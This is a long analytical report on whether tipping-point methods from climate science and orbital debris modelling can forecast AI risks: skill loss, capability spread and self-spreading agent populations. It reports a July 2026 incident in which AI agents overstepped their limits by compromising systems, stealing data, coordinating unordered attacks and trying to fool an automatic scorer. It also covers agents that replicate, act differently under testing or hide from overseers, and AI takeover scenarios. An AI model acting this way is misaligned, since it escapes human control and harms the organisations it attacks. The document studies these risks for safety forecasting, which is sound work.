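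They also relied heavily on AI to read the material, and much of the analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have. Counts from simple text searches, such as the number of messages, are more reliable than the model's judgements about motives.

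### Was it a warning shot?

Ajeya Cotra thinks the incident was a warning, and fears there may not be another as clear. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity after the investigation, she says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" when measured from known cases of AI systems cheating on tests six months earlier.

Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. Those agents could weaken the systems meant to detect them and bring in newer models as the company handed over more of its work. The July agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra worries that a later group could hide from people, and that the signals that eventually exposed the July group would then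 be missing.

The 50% is an impression, and nobody has a scale for measuring it. The remaining steps may be much harder than those the agents have already taken. They would have to obtain computing power nobody had assigned to them and avoid people actively looking for them. The evidence up to 13 July does not show them doing either. Her point about detection does not depend on the percentage, though, because OpenAI was slow to recognise even agents that were easy to notice.

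OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in a statement quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Its technical report describes an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In preliminary tests, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software of its public products. The incident may therefore be weak evidence of how often ordinary users' agents would behave this way. It looks less like an outlier within OpenAI's own research, where agents had been leaving one another notes since May.

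Others find the agents' intentions less alarming. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's disclosure a PR announcement first and an admission of fault second. His complaint about tone is fair, but Hugging Face had reported the attack five days before OpenAI's disclosure, before either company knew whose agents were responsible.

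*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new, and asks why it changed people's minds when earlier evidence had not. The paper is largely right about the individual behaviours, though the scale was new, with hundreds of agents working together on an attack that nobody had ordered. OpenAI's slow response is harder to excuse because the behaviours were familiar. By the end of June, people at the company had seen agents exchange messages, reach the internet and probe its internal network, which was enough to justify pausing the evaluation without a better forecast.

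## Do general warning signs of tipping points work where no model exists?

Debris modellers can calculate a threshold because they know what creates fragments and what removes them. Nobody understands populations of AI agents that well, or how handing much of their work to AI affects people. Ecologists and climate scientists often have the same problem. Some of them look for statistical signs that a system is nearing a tipping point, a threshold beyond which it moves to a different state and tends to stay there. In principle, anyone with a long enough series of measurements can calculate these signs without knowing how the system works.

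### Critical slowing down

A stable system returns to its normal state after a small shock. Near a tipping point, the forces that bring it back get weaker, so it recovers more slowly. Researchers call this critical slowing down. *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) compares the system to a ball in a cup whose sides become flatter. The same nudge sends the ball further, and it takes longer to roll back.

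If x is the system's distance from its normal state, the simplest equation for this is

dx = −λx dt + σ dB

The first term pulls the system back at the recovery rate λ, and the second adds random shocks of typical size σ. The correlation between x at one moment and x one time step later, called the autocorrelation, is e^(−λ). The variance of x is σ²/(2λ).

| Recovery rate λ | Autocorrelation | Variance (in units of σ²) | Time for half a shock to fade |
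|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.7 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1 | 1.4 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5 | 6.9 steps |

When λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance rises tenfold. The fluctuations get larger and last longer, even though the shocks stay the same size.

An orbital debris population should also recover more slowly from disturbances as it nears its tipping point. In the stability model, an excess of fragments fades at 1 − R times the rate that drag alone would produce, so at R = 0.9 it takes ten times as long. Drag alone can take centuries to clear fragments at high altitudes, so the slowdown there would take too long to observe to serve as a warning.

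### Successes in the laboratory and in hindsight

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reports that controlled experiments with lasers and squid nerve fibres have confirmed that critical slowing down happens. The review also describes an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, which found that autocorrelation rose before all of them, including the shift 34 million years ago that left Antarctica covered in ice.

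The end of the African Humid Period, when the Sahara and East Africa dried out, is a well-documented natural case. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* reports that the climate began to flicker more than a thousand years before the change, with extreme events lasting 20 to 80 years. Flickering is a related warning sign in which a system briefly enters its future state before moving there for good. The climate also flickered before a similar transition about 379,000 years ago. Even in hindsight, the flickering makes it hard to say exactly when the climate tipped.

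The climate examples are all biased by hindsight, because researchers chose them knowing that a shift had happened. The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings have warned that this produces false alarms. A system that is not approaching any threshold can still collapse after a run of unlucky shocks. Before it collapses, it drifts in one direction and stays far from its normal state, which raises variance and autocorrelation. Someone who studies only collapsed systems will find many cases like this and conclude that the warning signs predicted the collapses.

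A warning sign that appears before most collapses can still be a false alarm most of the time. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of systems near a threshold and in 20% of stable ones. If 5% of the monitored systems are near a threshold, only about 17% of those showing the sign will be near one. Boettiger and Hastings found in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) that common indicators can have high error rates even under favourable assumptions, and that an indicator based on a model of the system can do better.

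### When will the Atlantic circulation collapse?

The best-known attempt to predict a date from these signs concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the currents that carry warm surface water north and return cold water south at depth. Scientists have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, so *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used a substitute, or "fingerprint". It was calculated by subtracting twice the global average from sea surface temperatures in part of the northern North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020, to remove the effect of global warming.

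The variance and autocorrelation of this series have been above their natural range since about 1970. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that the circulation has been moving towards a tipping point at a constant speed since 1924, and calculated when it would arrive:

| Version | Estimated year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, April 2023 | 2057 | 2034–2128 |
| Published paper, July 2023 | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
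| Same, subtracting the global average once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Same, subtracting it three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

The factor of two comes from calibrating the fingerprint against another estimate of the circulation, so it is not arbitrary. But changing one correction moves the result by 58 years, so the result is much less certain than its interval suggests.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method and two others on 10,000 simulated series from a system that cannot tip. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method gave a collapse date for every series, one of the others did so for about three-quarters, and the third for about half. All three methods assume that a tipping point exists and estimate only when it will come. They also assume that the pressure on the system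 will keep growing as it has in the past. For carbon dioxide, Ben-Yami and colleagues think this second assumption holds only in an extreme scenario with no climate policy and rapid growth in fossil fuel use.

This dispute is mostly about the date. Niklas Boers, one of Ben-Yami's co-authors, had himself reported warning signs for the AMOC in 2021. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) also concludes that the danger is growing, but *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that the circulation has weakened. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found no abrupt collapse this century in any of the latest generation of climate models, but *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that the panel had less confidence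 in this finding than before.

Warning signs have had mixed results in simulated collapses of the Atlantic overturning circulation, where the outcome is known. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, got up to 250 years' warning in a full climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) used 50,000 simulated collapses and found that the standard indicators had no predictive skill 200 years ahead. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, used a model where the circulation can shut down in two stages and found it hard to tell from the signs whether a partial or a full collapse was coming.

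van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the standard signs depended on which years before the collapse they analysed. They proposed watching how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concluded that the AMOC is on its way to tipping. Their indicator may well be better, but they derived it from a simulation of the mechanism, so it gives up the advantage of not needing a model.

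### Why the signs fail

Critical slowing down occurs only when a system loses stability gradually. A single large shock can push a system over a threshold while its recovery rate is still high, with no slowing to detect beforehand. Fang, Wang and colleagues explain in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) that the warning signs also fail when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up.

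Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulates a simple system that initially recovers from a shock in about half a time unit. Conditions cross the threshold after 7.5 units, or about 15 recovery times. Averaged over 10,000 runs, the strong warning comes long after the crossing, just before the system leaves its old state. An analyst with only one run would see an even weaker signal. However, a system that lags behind its conditions can be past its threshold but not yet past its point of no return, so it may still recover if someone reverses those conditions in time.

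Fast change can also cause false alarms. In the simulations in *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026), the standard indicators tended to flag runs that did not tip. Even when change is slow, variance and autocorrelation can both rise because the shocks to the system have become more persistent (*Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, 2026).

Choosing what to measure is difficult. Lohmann reports that the strength of the AMOC, which seems the obvious choice, gives no warning before a collapse in several models. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in systems with several variables, the warning signs may appear only very close to the threshold.

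Lohmann calls the result a "catch-22". If the variance rises, an analyst still has to show that the cause is the system's slower recovery from disturbances, and then work out whether a large or small change will follow. Both steps usually require a detailed model, which the warning signs were supposed to make unnecessary. He still thinks the signs can serve as one of several lines of evidence.

### A proposed threshold for losing skills to AI

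*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) suggests using these signs to detect when people are about to become dependent on AI. The model's two quantities are people's skill, H, and the share of tasks they delegate to AI, D, both between 0 and 1. The number K is the AI's ability relative to a human expert's.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

People learn only from tasks they still do themselves, at a rate set by α, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε lets them start again from zero skill. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate, at a rate set by β. They delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ) and when other people delegate (δ). As their skill falls, the AI's advantage grows, and they delegate even more.

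When K is below 1, there are two stable outcomes. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose all their skill. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation and an AI that was unavailable 5% of the time:

| AI ability K | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

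They call the point of steepest decline K* and place it at about 0.85. K* moved between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the rates of learning, forgetting and delegation and the range of tasks the AI could do. But every simulated person started with a skill of about 0.8. People delegate more once the AI is better than they are, so K* probably depends on that starting value too.

The claim that lost skill is almost impossible to regain is weaker than the paper suggests. According to its supplement, someone with no skill would need about 2,000 steps without AI to get back to half of full skill, but solving the paper's equation with the same values gives about 92. At the baseline forgetting rate, someone who delegates everything takes about 154 steps to fall from full skill to 1%, so relearning is not much slower than forgetting. In this model, people stay dependent mainly because they keep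 delegating while the AI is available.

### Evidence that people lose skills

Park and colleagues took their forgetting rates from four earlier studies. In one, students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions for four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower than other students on exams taken without it. In another, 19 experienced endoscopists worked with AI for 12 weeks, and their detection rate for precancerous growths without it fell by 21%. In the third, 38% of the airline pilots studied failed basic awareness tasks in a simulator after years of relying on autopilot. In the fourth, people who used satellite navigation more over three years had a larger decline in spatial memory.

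The endoscopy result is the most worrying because it compares experienced doctors' performance before and after they used AI. The students may have learned less than their classmates without losing anything they already knew. Park and colleagues also fitted each forgetting rate to a single decline, so the model was bound to reproduce all four declines.

Ordinary forgetting would produce the same declines, so none of this shows that there is a threshold. But with ordinary forgetting, people should recover once they start practising again, whereas under the threshold model recovery should stall below a certain level. As evidence, Park and colleagues cite students whose skills did not decline when they used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers. Those students had practised throughout, however, so their result is about preventing skill loss and provides little evidence about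 recovering from it.

Their longest data series comes from PISA, an international school test run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They fitted the model to 102 mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With only three parameters, it accounts for about 95% of the variation. However, they used internet adoption to represent technology because there was hardly any AI to measure, as ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. The OECD average fell by 28 points over the period, and 17 of those points were lost between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic also disrupted schools.

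Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data support their forgetting rates but not the threshold, K*, which they describe as a hypothesis. They did not test whether any warning sign appears before the threshold, in real data or in their simulations.

Skill data may not give much warning. Park and colleagues attribute the collapse at K* to random fluctuations, because the skilled state in their equations stays stable until K reaches 1. Near that state, skill recovers from a small dip at a rate of about 0.05 per step whatever the value of K. But a temporary rise in delegation fades more slowly as K increases. Its rate is γ(1 − K), which drops from 0.25 at K = 0.5 to 0.075 at K = 0.85. If the model is right, records of how much people delegate should therefore show slowing recovery more clearly than their test scores do.

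AI may also have crossed K* too quickly for either kind of data to help. Park and colleagues estimate K from four benchmarks and get 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4. By these estimates, AI crossed the proposed threshold with a single new model in March 2023. They regard the values as upper bounds because benchmarks may overstate how well AI does real work, but later models scored between 0.94 and 0.96.

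### How much data the method needs

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give a formula for how long a series has to be before a rise in variance stands out from chance. Detecting a fall in λ from 1 to 0.1 takes a baseline period and a recent period of roughly 70 to 100 time steps each, depending on how strict the test is. A fall from 1 to 0.8 takes 500 to 700. One time step here is the time the system initially needs to recover from a shock, so slow systems need very long records:

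| Initial recovery time | Each period, at 100 recovery times |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 days |
| 1 week | 2 years |
| 1 month | 8 years |
| 1 year | 100 years |

Conditions have to stay roughly constant within each period, and the measurement method must not change. The interval between measurements also has to be shorter than the recovery time. PISA has seven rounds in 19 years, so its record is too short and its measurements are too infrequent. A hospital's records of individual procedures could be detailed enough. But if doctors take a month to recover from a disruption, the two periods add up to about 16 years, and the hospital would replace its AI system several times in between. Benchmark scores for AI models have a similar problem, because each new model changes the system under observation.

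Logs of running agents come closest to providing enough data for these warning signs. If a disturbance among agents fades within an hour, two four-day periods of logs might be enough, provided the operator keeps the model, the workload and the number of agents steady. The logs could then reveal a gradual loss of stability, but they would probably not have helped in the July 2026 incident, where participation in the attack jumped after one agent posted a working method.

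Measuring recovery directly would be quicker for human skills. Scheffer and colleagues note that a small, deliberate disturbance can reveal the recovery rate, so there is no need to wait for natural shocks. A hospital could schedule regular sessions without AI and record how well its doctors do at first and how fast they improve. The sessions might also protect the skill they measure. In Park and colleagues' simulations at K = 0.9, doing one task in five without AI raised average final skill from 0.16 to 0.31.

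## Which debris methods carry over to AI, and where does the comparison fail?

Statistical warning signs need long records of a system that stays the same, and few AI systems stay the same for long. Debris modellers instead describe the process first and then look for the few numbers they need. A forecaster could try six of their methods on AI. The table gives each method two ratings, one for the spread of a capability and one for the growth of an agent population, because these are very different problems.

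| Debris method | AI process | Quantity to measure | Who measures it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of additions and losses | Capabilities | Copies made and deleted | Hosting sites count downloads, not deletions | Fails for copies, works for unrepaired flaws |
| | Agents | Agents started and shut down per hour | Operators can, for agents they host | Carries over |
| Calibration from breakups | Capabilities | Lag and cost at past releases | AISI, Epoch AI | Carries over, but dates quickly |
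| | Agents | Success rate and survival time of new agents | Laboratories measure success, mostly on undefended machines | Carries over for one model generation |
| Stopping the supply | Capabilities | Spread after all leading developers stop | Nobody could run this test | Fails |
| | Agents | Agents still active after launches stop | OpenAI did not run this test in July 2026 | The best match |
| Independent models | Capabilities | Lags estimated by unrelated methods | AISI and Epoch AI, by similar methods | Carries over in part |
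| | Agents | Rival predictions of the same trial | Needs a second research team | Promising |
| Near misses | Capabilities | Failed thefts of weights | Developers would hold the records | Weak |
| | Agents | Share of runs with a blocked forbidden action | Operators can, from their logs | Shows trends only |
| Whole constellation | Capabilities | Everything people can build from a release | Testers can try some of it before release | Carries over in part |
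| | Agents | Critical size of a whole deployment | OpenAI's published security-related tests stop at 16 agents | Carries over, and is the most urgent |

### Additions and losses

In the debris formula, the number of fragments depends on how fast they appear and how long each one lasts. Nothing removes copies of a published model at a significant rate, so an equivalent formula for models would count only new copies.

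The same arithmetic does work for the flaws that attackers find with a hacking model. If they find 50 usable flaws a month in a product and each stays open for three months, about 150 are open at any time. Repairing each flaw in one month would cut that to 50, however many people have the model. Someone forecasting the harm from a published model should therefore count open flaws rather than copies of the model.

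*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) models online archives as a balance of flows, in which people and AI systems both add material and learn from it. In the simulations, a moderate amount of AI content did no lasting damage. When AI content dominated and people relied too heavily on AI answers, human skill collapsed, the archive deteriorated and eventually the AI models got worse too. The researchers calibrated the model on Wikipedia data from before and after ChatGPT's release. Wikipedia suits such a model unusually well because it keeps a public edit history.

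The balance carries over to agents almost unchanged. R is the number of agents each agent adds before somebody shuts it down, and an operator can count both additions and shutdowns. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the mix of models and tools stays the same as the population grows. That assumption would have failed in Palisade Research's replication test, because Claude Opus 4.6 installed copies of a weaker model. A population like that could grow in its first generation and shrink in the next, so an operator should count each type of agent separately.

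### Calibration

Lewis and Kessler had usable data from six breakups. They found no readily available radar measurements of the fragments from two later weapons tests, India's in 2019 and Russia's in 2021. The full fragment data from the DebriSat impact test are also not public.

AI researchers can produce far more data than debris researchers can. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials of a self-spreading instruction for a single paper. But such trials may not resemble the real world, because replication tests use machines with planted weaknesses, whereas the P-78 satellite broke up in actual orbit.

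Crawley and Tanaka also cite evidence on groups larger than the 16 agents in OpenAI's security-related results. In a study by Zhan and colleagues, the success rate at reproducing software rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. This supports the general shape of Crawley and Tanaka's curve. But reproducing software is a very different task from breaking into computers, so the study does not establish the collaboration gain that the critical size depends on.

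A forecast calibrated on past releases can predict reasonably well how a capability will spread over the next few months, but longer forecasts quickly diverge. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls. Two estimates that cover the whole process of making a model have it falling by factors of 3.5 and 10 a year. After three years, the same capability would need about 1/43 of the original computing power by the first estimate and 1/1,000 by the second.

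### Stopping the supply

The closest published AI counterpart to ESA's no-launch simulation is what Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. In this scenario, AI progress keeps speeding up even though outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stay constant.

The model describes a loop in which more capable AI systems help to find better algorithms, which make the next systems more capable. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along the loop gives the loop's strength. Progress accelerates if the sum of the loop's strength and the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones is more than 1.

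Cunningham and colleagues calculate from existing data that each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to reach the threshold. They estimate that the increase has been roughly 9% per point since coding agents appeared, or 60% of that minimum, based on how much AI engineers say AI helps them. They think the figure has been rising and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

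Unlike ESA's test, this calculation holds the outside inputs constant instead of cutting them to zero, and it tests whether progress would accelerate, not whether it would continue. AI could stay below the 15% threshold and still improve every year. The calculation also covers only research inside AI companies, so its result cannot be used to measure the spread of capabilities or the number of agents. There are no public data for one of its inputs, the amount the companies spend on running models for research.

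A real test of how capabilities spread would require every capable developer to stop at once. Published weights would clearly stay in circulation, but this method cannot show whether imitators and independent developers would still catch up.

Agents suit the method much better. Suppose testers start 1,000 agents in a sealed network and then launch no more. After 22 generations, about 100 agents will be left if R is 0.9, and there will be about 8,100 if R is 1.1. If each generation takes an hour, the test takes less than a day. Debris modellers have to simulate this because 22 generations of collisions would take centuries. The testers would need a seal that could contain 8,100 agents. They would also need to leave the agents' notes and files in place, since in July 2026 those outlasted the agents that wrote them.

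### Independent models and near misses

Lewis and Kessler report that detailed simulations since 2001 have predicted runaway growth at the same altitudes as the simple formula. However, NASA's model predicts linear growth overall for the next 200 years, even with continued launches, according to the journalist Jon Kelvey, who interviewed seven experts for *Aerospace America*. ESA's engineers told him that debris would more than double over that time without any launches. These forecasts may conflict less than they seem to, because linear growth can also double a population.

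AISI's and Epoch AI's latest estimates of how far open-weight models lag in cyber abilities agree well, but both use the same method, so a flaw in it would affect both. The date when attackers first use a capability in practice would be a more independent check.

For agent populations, Crawley and Tanaka tried several forms of collaboration and got very different critical sizes, but they built all the variants themselves. It would be more informative if two teams with different models each predicted the result of a sealed trial before it started. Comparable predictions about orbital debris might take a century to test.

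Counts of near misses are harder to transfer to AI. MIT AeroAstro's *Is low Earth orbit getting too crowded?* reports that the share of satellites making more than ten avoidance manoeuvres a month rose from 0.2% in 2019 to 1.4% by early 2025. A share is a better measure than a count, since it doesn't rise merely because there are more satellites. The equivalent for agents would be the share of runs in which a control blocks a forbidden action.

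In orbit, near misses and collisions are related by geometry, so the rate of near misses can be used to estimate the rate of collisions. No similar relationship connects blocked port sweeps to successful break-ins. Blocked actions can therefore show whether things are getting worse, if the monitoring hasn't changed, but not how close a population of AI systems is to its threshold.

Failed attempts to steal a model's weights are even less reassuring. Suppose a developer stopped all 40 serious attempts last year. That record is consistent with a success rate of up to about 7% per attempt, which would mean nearly three thefts in a typical year, and a theft cannot be undone.

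### A fleet instead of one satellite

Lewis complains that national regulators mostly judge a constellation by the risk from one satellite that cannot manoeuvre. They treat the risk of hitting a large object as zero while a satellite can steer. A fleet of 100,000 satellites can easily pass such a test, because nobody adds up the risks or considers what the fragments of one satellite do to the rest. Lewis's alternative needs only information that operators already file with their applications, and each constellation either passes or fails.

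Testing an AI agent alone repeats the regulators' mistake. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) proposes a multi-agent version of the model card, a developer's description of a new model's traits and performance. Companies would test how different models interact and publish the results. Governments might have to require this, since companies may not want to share data with one another. National AI safety institutes had begun joint tests by then, but their scenarios did not cover systemwide risk.

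Lewis's method requires a satellite's mass, area and altitude, and the size of the fleet. A comparable filing for AI agents could list the planned number of agents, the largest group tested, the channels that connect them and the time the operator needs to stop them all. Even without a reliable formula, a regulator could see from the filing that, for example, a company planned to deploy 10,000 agents after testing them only in groups of at most 16.

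Once a model's weights are published, the fleet is everything people can build from them. As GLM-5.3 showed, further training can make a public base model much better at hacking. A developer can try such training before publishing, but somebody may later find a better method.

### Where the comparison fails

Satellite operators dodge debris, but the debris does not adapt to them. AI agents and their defenders both adapt, so a loss rate from last month may already be too high or too low. When OpenAI replaced the package store that its agents had misused, for example, the agents found another way to leave notes within about a day of restarting. An agent could also behave differently if it recognised that it was in a test.

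Tracking networks follow satellites whether or not the owners cooperate. Their catalogue leaves out roughly 100 million pieces between 1 mm and 1 cm across, and Forethought attributes more than 95% of mission-ending collisions to pieces of about this size. The critical number can still be estimated because it depends on whole satellites and on fragments heavy enough to break one up, most of which radar can see. With AI, agents on computers they have taken over and private copies of open-weight models are the hardest objects to count and matter most to a forecast. Even within its own systems, OpenAI overlooked one version of its research model until 29 July.

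Another difference is that atmospheric drag removes debris from orbit, whereas model weights do not wear out when copied. According to NASA's Mark Matney and others whom Kelvey interviewed, dead satellites fall within a few years from 400 to 500 km, but take decades from 600 km, centuries from 800 to 900 km and millennia from 1,000 km. Forethought adds that a cascade eventually limits itself, because collisions break fragments into ever smaller pieces, which fall sooner. Running AI agents do face something like drag, because their budgets run out and operators shut them down, but only while somebody else controls their computers.

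The debris parameters barely changed in 24 years, whereas in Crawley and Tanaka's formula, one new generation of models could cut the critical size of an agent population to less than a tenth of its previous value. Even with stable parameters, the debris forecast was vulnerable to changes in traffic. In 2001, Kessler and Anz-Meador suggested that the crowding below 670 km might not matter, because drag would clear the fragments quickly. SpaceX then filled part of that region with Starlink satellites, and by 2025 part of it was at or above the runaway threshold. Anyone forecasting agent populations has to predict both how many agents people will deploy and how the parameters will change.

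The two formulas also differ in their sensitivity to errors. If the number of heavy fragments per breakup is 10% too low, the runaway threshold comes out about 10% too high. In the agent formula, a small percentage error in the collaboration gain produces a percentage error in the critical size that is about ln(critical size / tested size) times as large. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, this factor is ln(463/16), or about 3.4, and a gain 10% lower would raise the critical size from 463 to about 670.

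The factor shrinks as the tested group grows. With half the critical number of agents it would be only 0.7, so an error in the gain would matter less than a similar error in the debris formula. But in the example, an error of one percentage point in the tested success rate would still move the critical size by roughly a third, whatever the size of the tested group.

Finally, AI agents act much faster than a debris cascade develops. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* argues that a cascade would take months to years, which is quicker than most estimates but leaves enough time to adapt. It also predicts that modellers would see the turning point coming. The July 2026 attack went from the first stolen data to hundreds of participants within days.

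Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models of AI feedback neglect the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. He borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. R determines whether a population grows, and the generation time determines how fast. Suppose that R is 2 and that nobody notices for nine days, as long as OpenAI took in July to link its agents to the theft of Hugging Face's data:

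| Generation time | Generations in nine days | Growth before anyone notices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 | 8-fold |
| 36 hours | 6 | 64-fold |
| 18 hours | 12 | 4,096-fold |

Halving the generation time squares the growth factor over a given period. A laboratory that measures only R, the growth factor per generation, will miss this change, since agents could become twice as fast while R stays the same. For debris, even a ten-year detection lag changes little, because a generation of collisions takes so long.

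### What is easier with AI

Investigators can track agents in more detail than debris researchers can track objects in orbit. In the July 2026 inquiry, they traced almost every sampled message to its author, whereas some orbiting objects have no known origin. An operator with logs of what each agent read and did could estimate R directly instead of inferring it from a model.

Experiments are also easier to repeat with AI agents than with debris, because nobody can rerun an orbit under chosen conditions. A laboratory can start the same population of agents a hundred times, then double the number of contacts between them and start it a hundred times more.

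The most important difference is that a company can switch off the models it hosts. It could shut down a population of hosted agents within hours of the population crossing its growth threshold. Removing debris from orbit is so slow that something else can hit an object before anyone removes it. ESA chose an old payload adapter from a Vega rocket as the target for a demonstration of debris removal, but something hit the adapter and knocked pieces off it before the mission could launch.

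The flash crash of 2010 is a precedent for recovering after a threshold has been crossed. Grey and Segerie describe how automated traders reacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars of market value within minutes, before human intervention restored stability. The market had not passed a point of no return, because people still controlled the exchanges. Developers lose this advantage once their agents run on computers they do not control or do not know about.

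### One threshold or many?

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) applies physical models of tipping points directly to AI. It describes an AI system by one number, x, which could be its degree of misalignment, and the system's conditions by another, α. Below a critical value of α, the system stays safely near x = 0. Above it, that state disappears or becomes unstable, and x jumps to a much larger value. Since α varies at random, the risk is the chance that it exceeds the critical value. The mathematics is standard, but forecasting with it requires deciding what α represents and measuring it.

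*Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025) treats the words inside an attention head, a basic component of language models, like interacting magnets, and derives a formula for when the output tips from good to bad. The formula covers only a single model's answers, so it cannot provide a threshold for a population.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps opposing arguments about AI risk, records sceptics' objection that extinction scenarios rest on simple models with no grounding in how AI works. The objection is fair when α is unspecified. But the debris formula is also simple, and people take it seriously because every term has a unit and researchers broke up satellites to measure the hardest one. People could come to trust Crawley and Tanaka's formula for the same reasons, since laboratories can measure its success and loss rates.

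A harder objection is that there may be no single critical density to find, even with a well-measured model. Kessler syndrome has no strict definition, and Kelvey found no consensus on whether it has begun. Freethink's *T-Minus* reports that Darren McKnight of LeoLabs expects it to come in three waves, and gives a possible timescale of weeks to centuries. Matney expects "a gradual degradation that's going to cost everybody more money". Economists say some orbits may become unprofitable well before they become unusable. If even a physical process like debris growth has no single tipping point, it seems odd to look for one in AI.

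One model shows what can go wrong. Nomura, Rella and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping Points of Space Debris in Low Earth Orbit*, describe all the debris in low Earth orbit with one equation:

ds/dt = αs² + βs + γ

Here s is the number of pieces, and α measures how readily they collide. β is the rate of explosions and other breakups minus the rate of removal, and γ is the debris from new launches. The model does not include altitude. With no launches and a net removal of 5% a year, debris shrinks if s is below 0.05/α and grows without limit if s is above it.

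Nomura and colleagues estimate α as 40/N², where N is the average number of tracked objects over the past 65 years. They take N to be about 10,000, which would put this tipping point at 125,000 pieces. If N were 20,000, it would be 500,000. They say they cannot calibrate the model exactly and intend it for teaching and policy discussions. In their model, as above the runaway threshold, debris becomes infinite only in the mathematics. Ord makes the same point about models of AI in which capability becomes infinite, arguing that something the model leaves out must prevent this.

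Debris modellers reply that they calculate a separate threshold for each altitude instead of using one density. Matney told Kelvey that debris grows exponentially at some altitudes and linearly at others. The same number of satellites can be harmless at 400 km and far too many at 900 km, and a single total would not show this difference.

This answer works well for debris, partly because altitude is an obvious way to divide up an orbit and because fragments mostly drift downwards. For agents, the natural division is by who can shut them down, which would give one critical size for a company's network and another for the open internet. But agents can move both ways between the two, so the combination could be above a threshold even if neither part is, as with the networked and isolated groups of agents described earlier.

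The eigenvalue calculation used for those groups also works here. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI research, where the feedback loops run through algorithms, chips, data and revenue. Many partial thresholds can therefore combine into an overall one, but calculating it requires measuring the links between environments as well as what happens inside each.

Crossing a partial threshold may also bring only a temporary surge in progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI improves only some of the algorithms that training depends on, so progress eventually stalls. Suppose two algorithms each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times as efficient makes the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient, and even if it needed no computing power at all, overall efficiency would only double. Similarly, in a band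 of orbits between its unstable and runaway thresholds, the amount of debris grows for a long time and then levels off.

The reply does not cover harm that builds up without any threshold. Kasirzadeh compares the final collapse on her accumulative route to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure, and omits the formal mathematics of such transitions as too technical for her paper. But a society could also lose its resilience steadily, without a sudden collapse. Forecasters would then have no critical number to calculate at any level, and would have to measure the resilience itself.

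## Should a threshold count as crossed on a forecast alone?

Forecasters who know a critical number may still be unable to prove that a system has passed it until after the point of no return. In that case, waiting for proof means acting too late, so the trigger for action has to rest on a forecast. Lewis's test for satellite constellations already works this way, since a regulator could apply it before the first launch. Whoever sets such a trigger must decide how early to act and how likely the crossing has to be.

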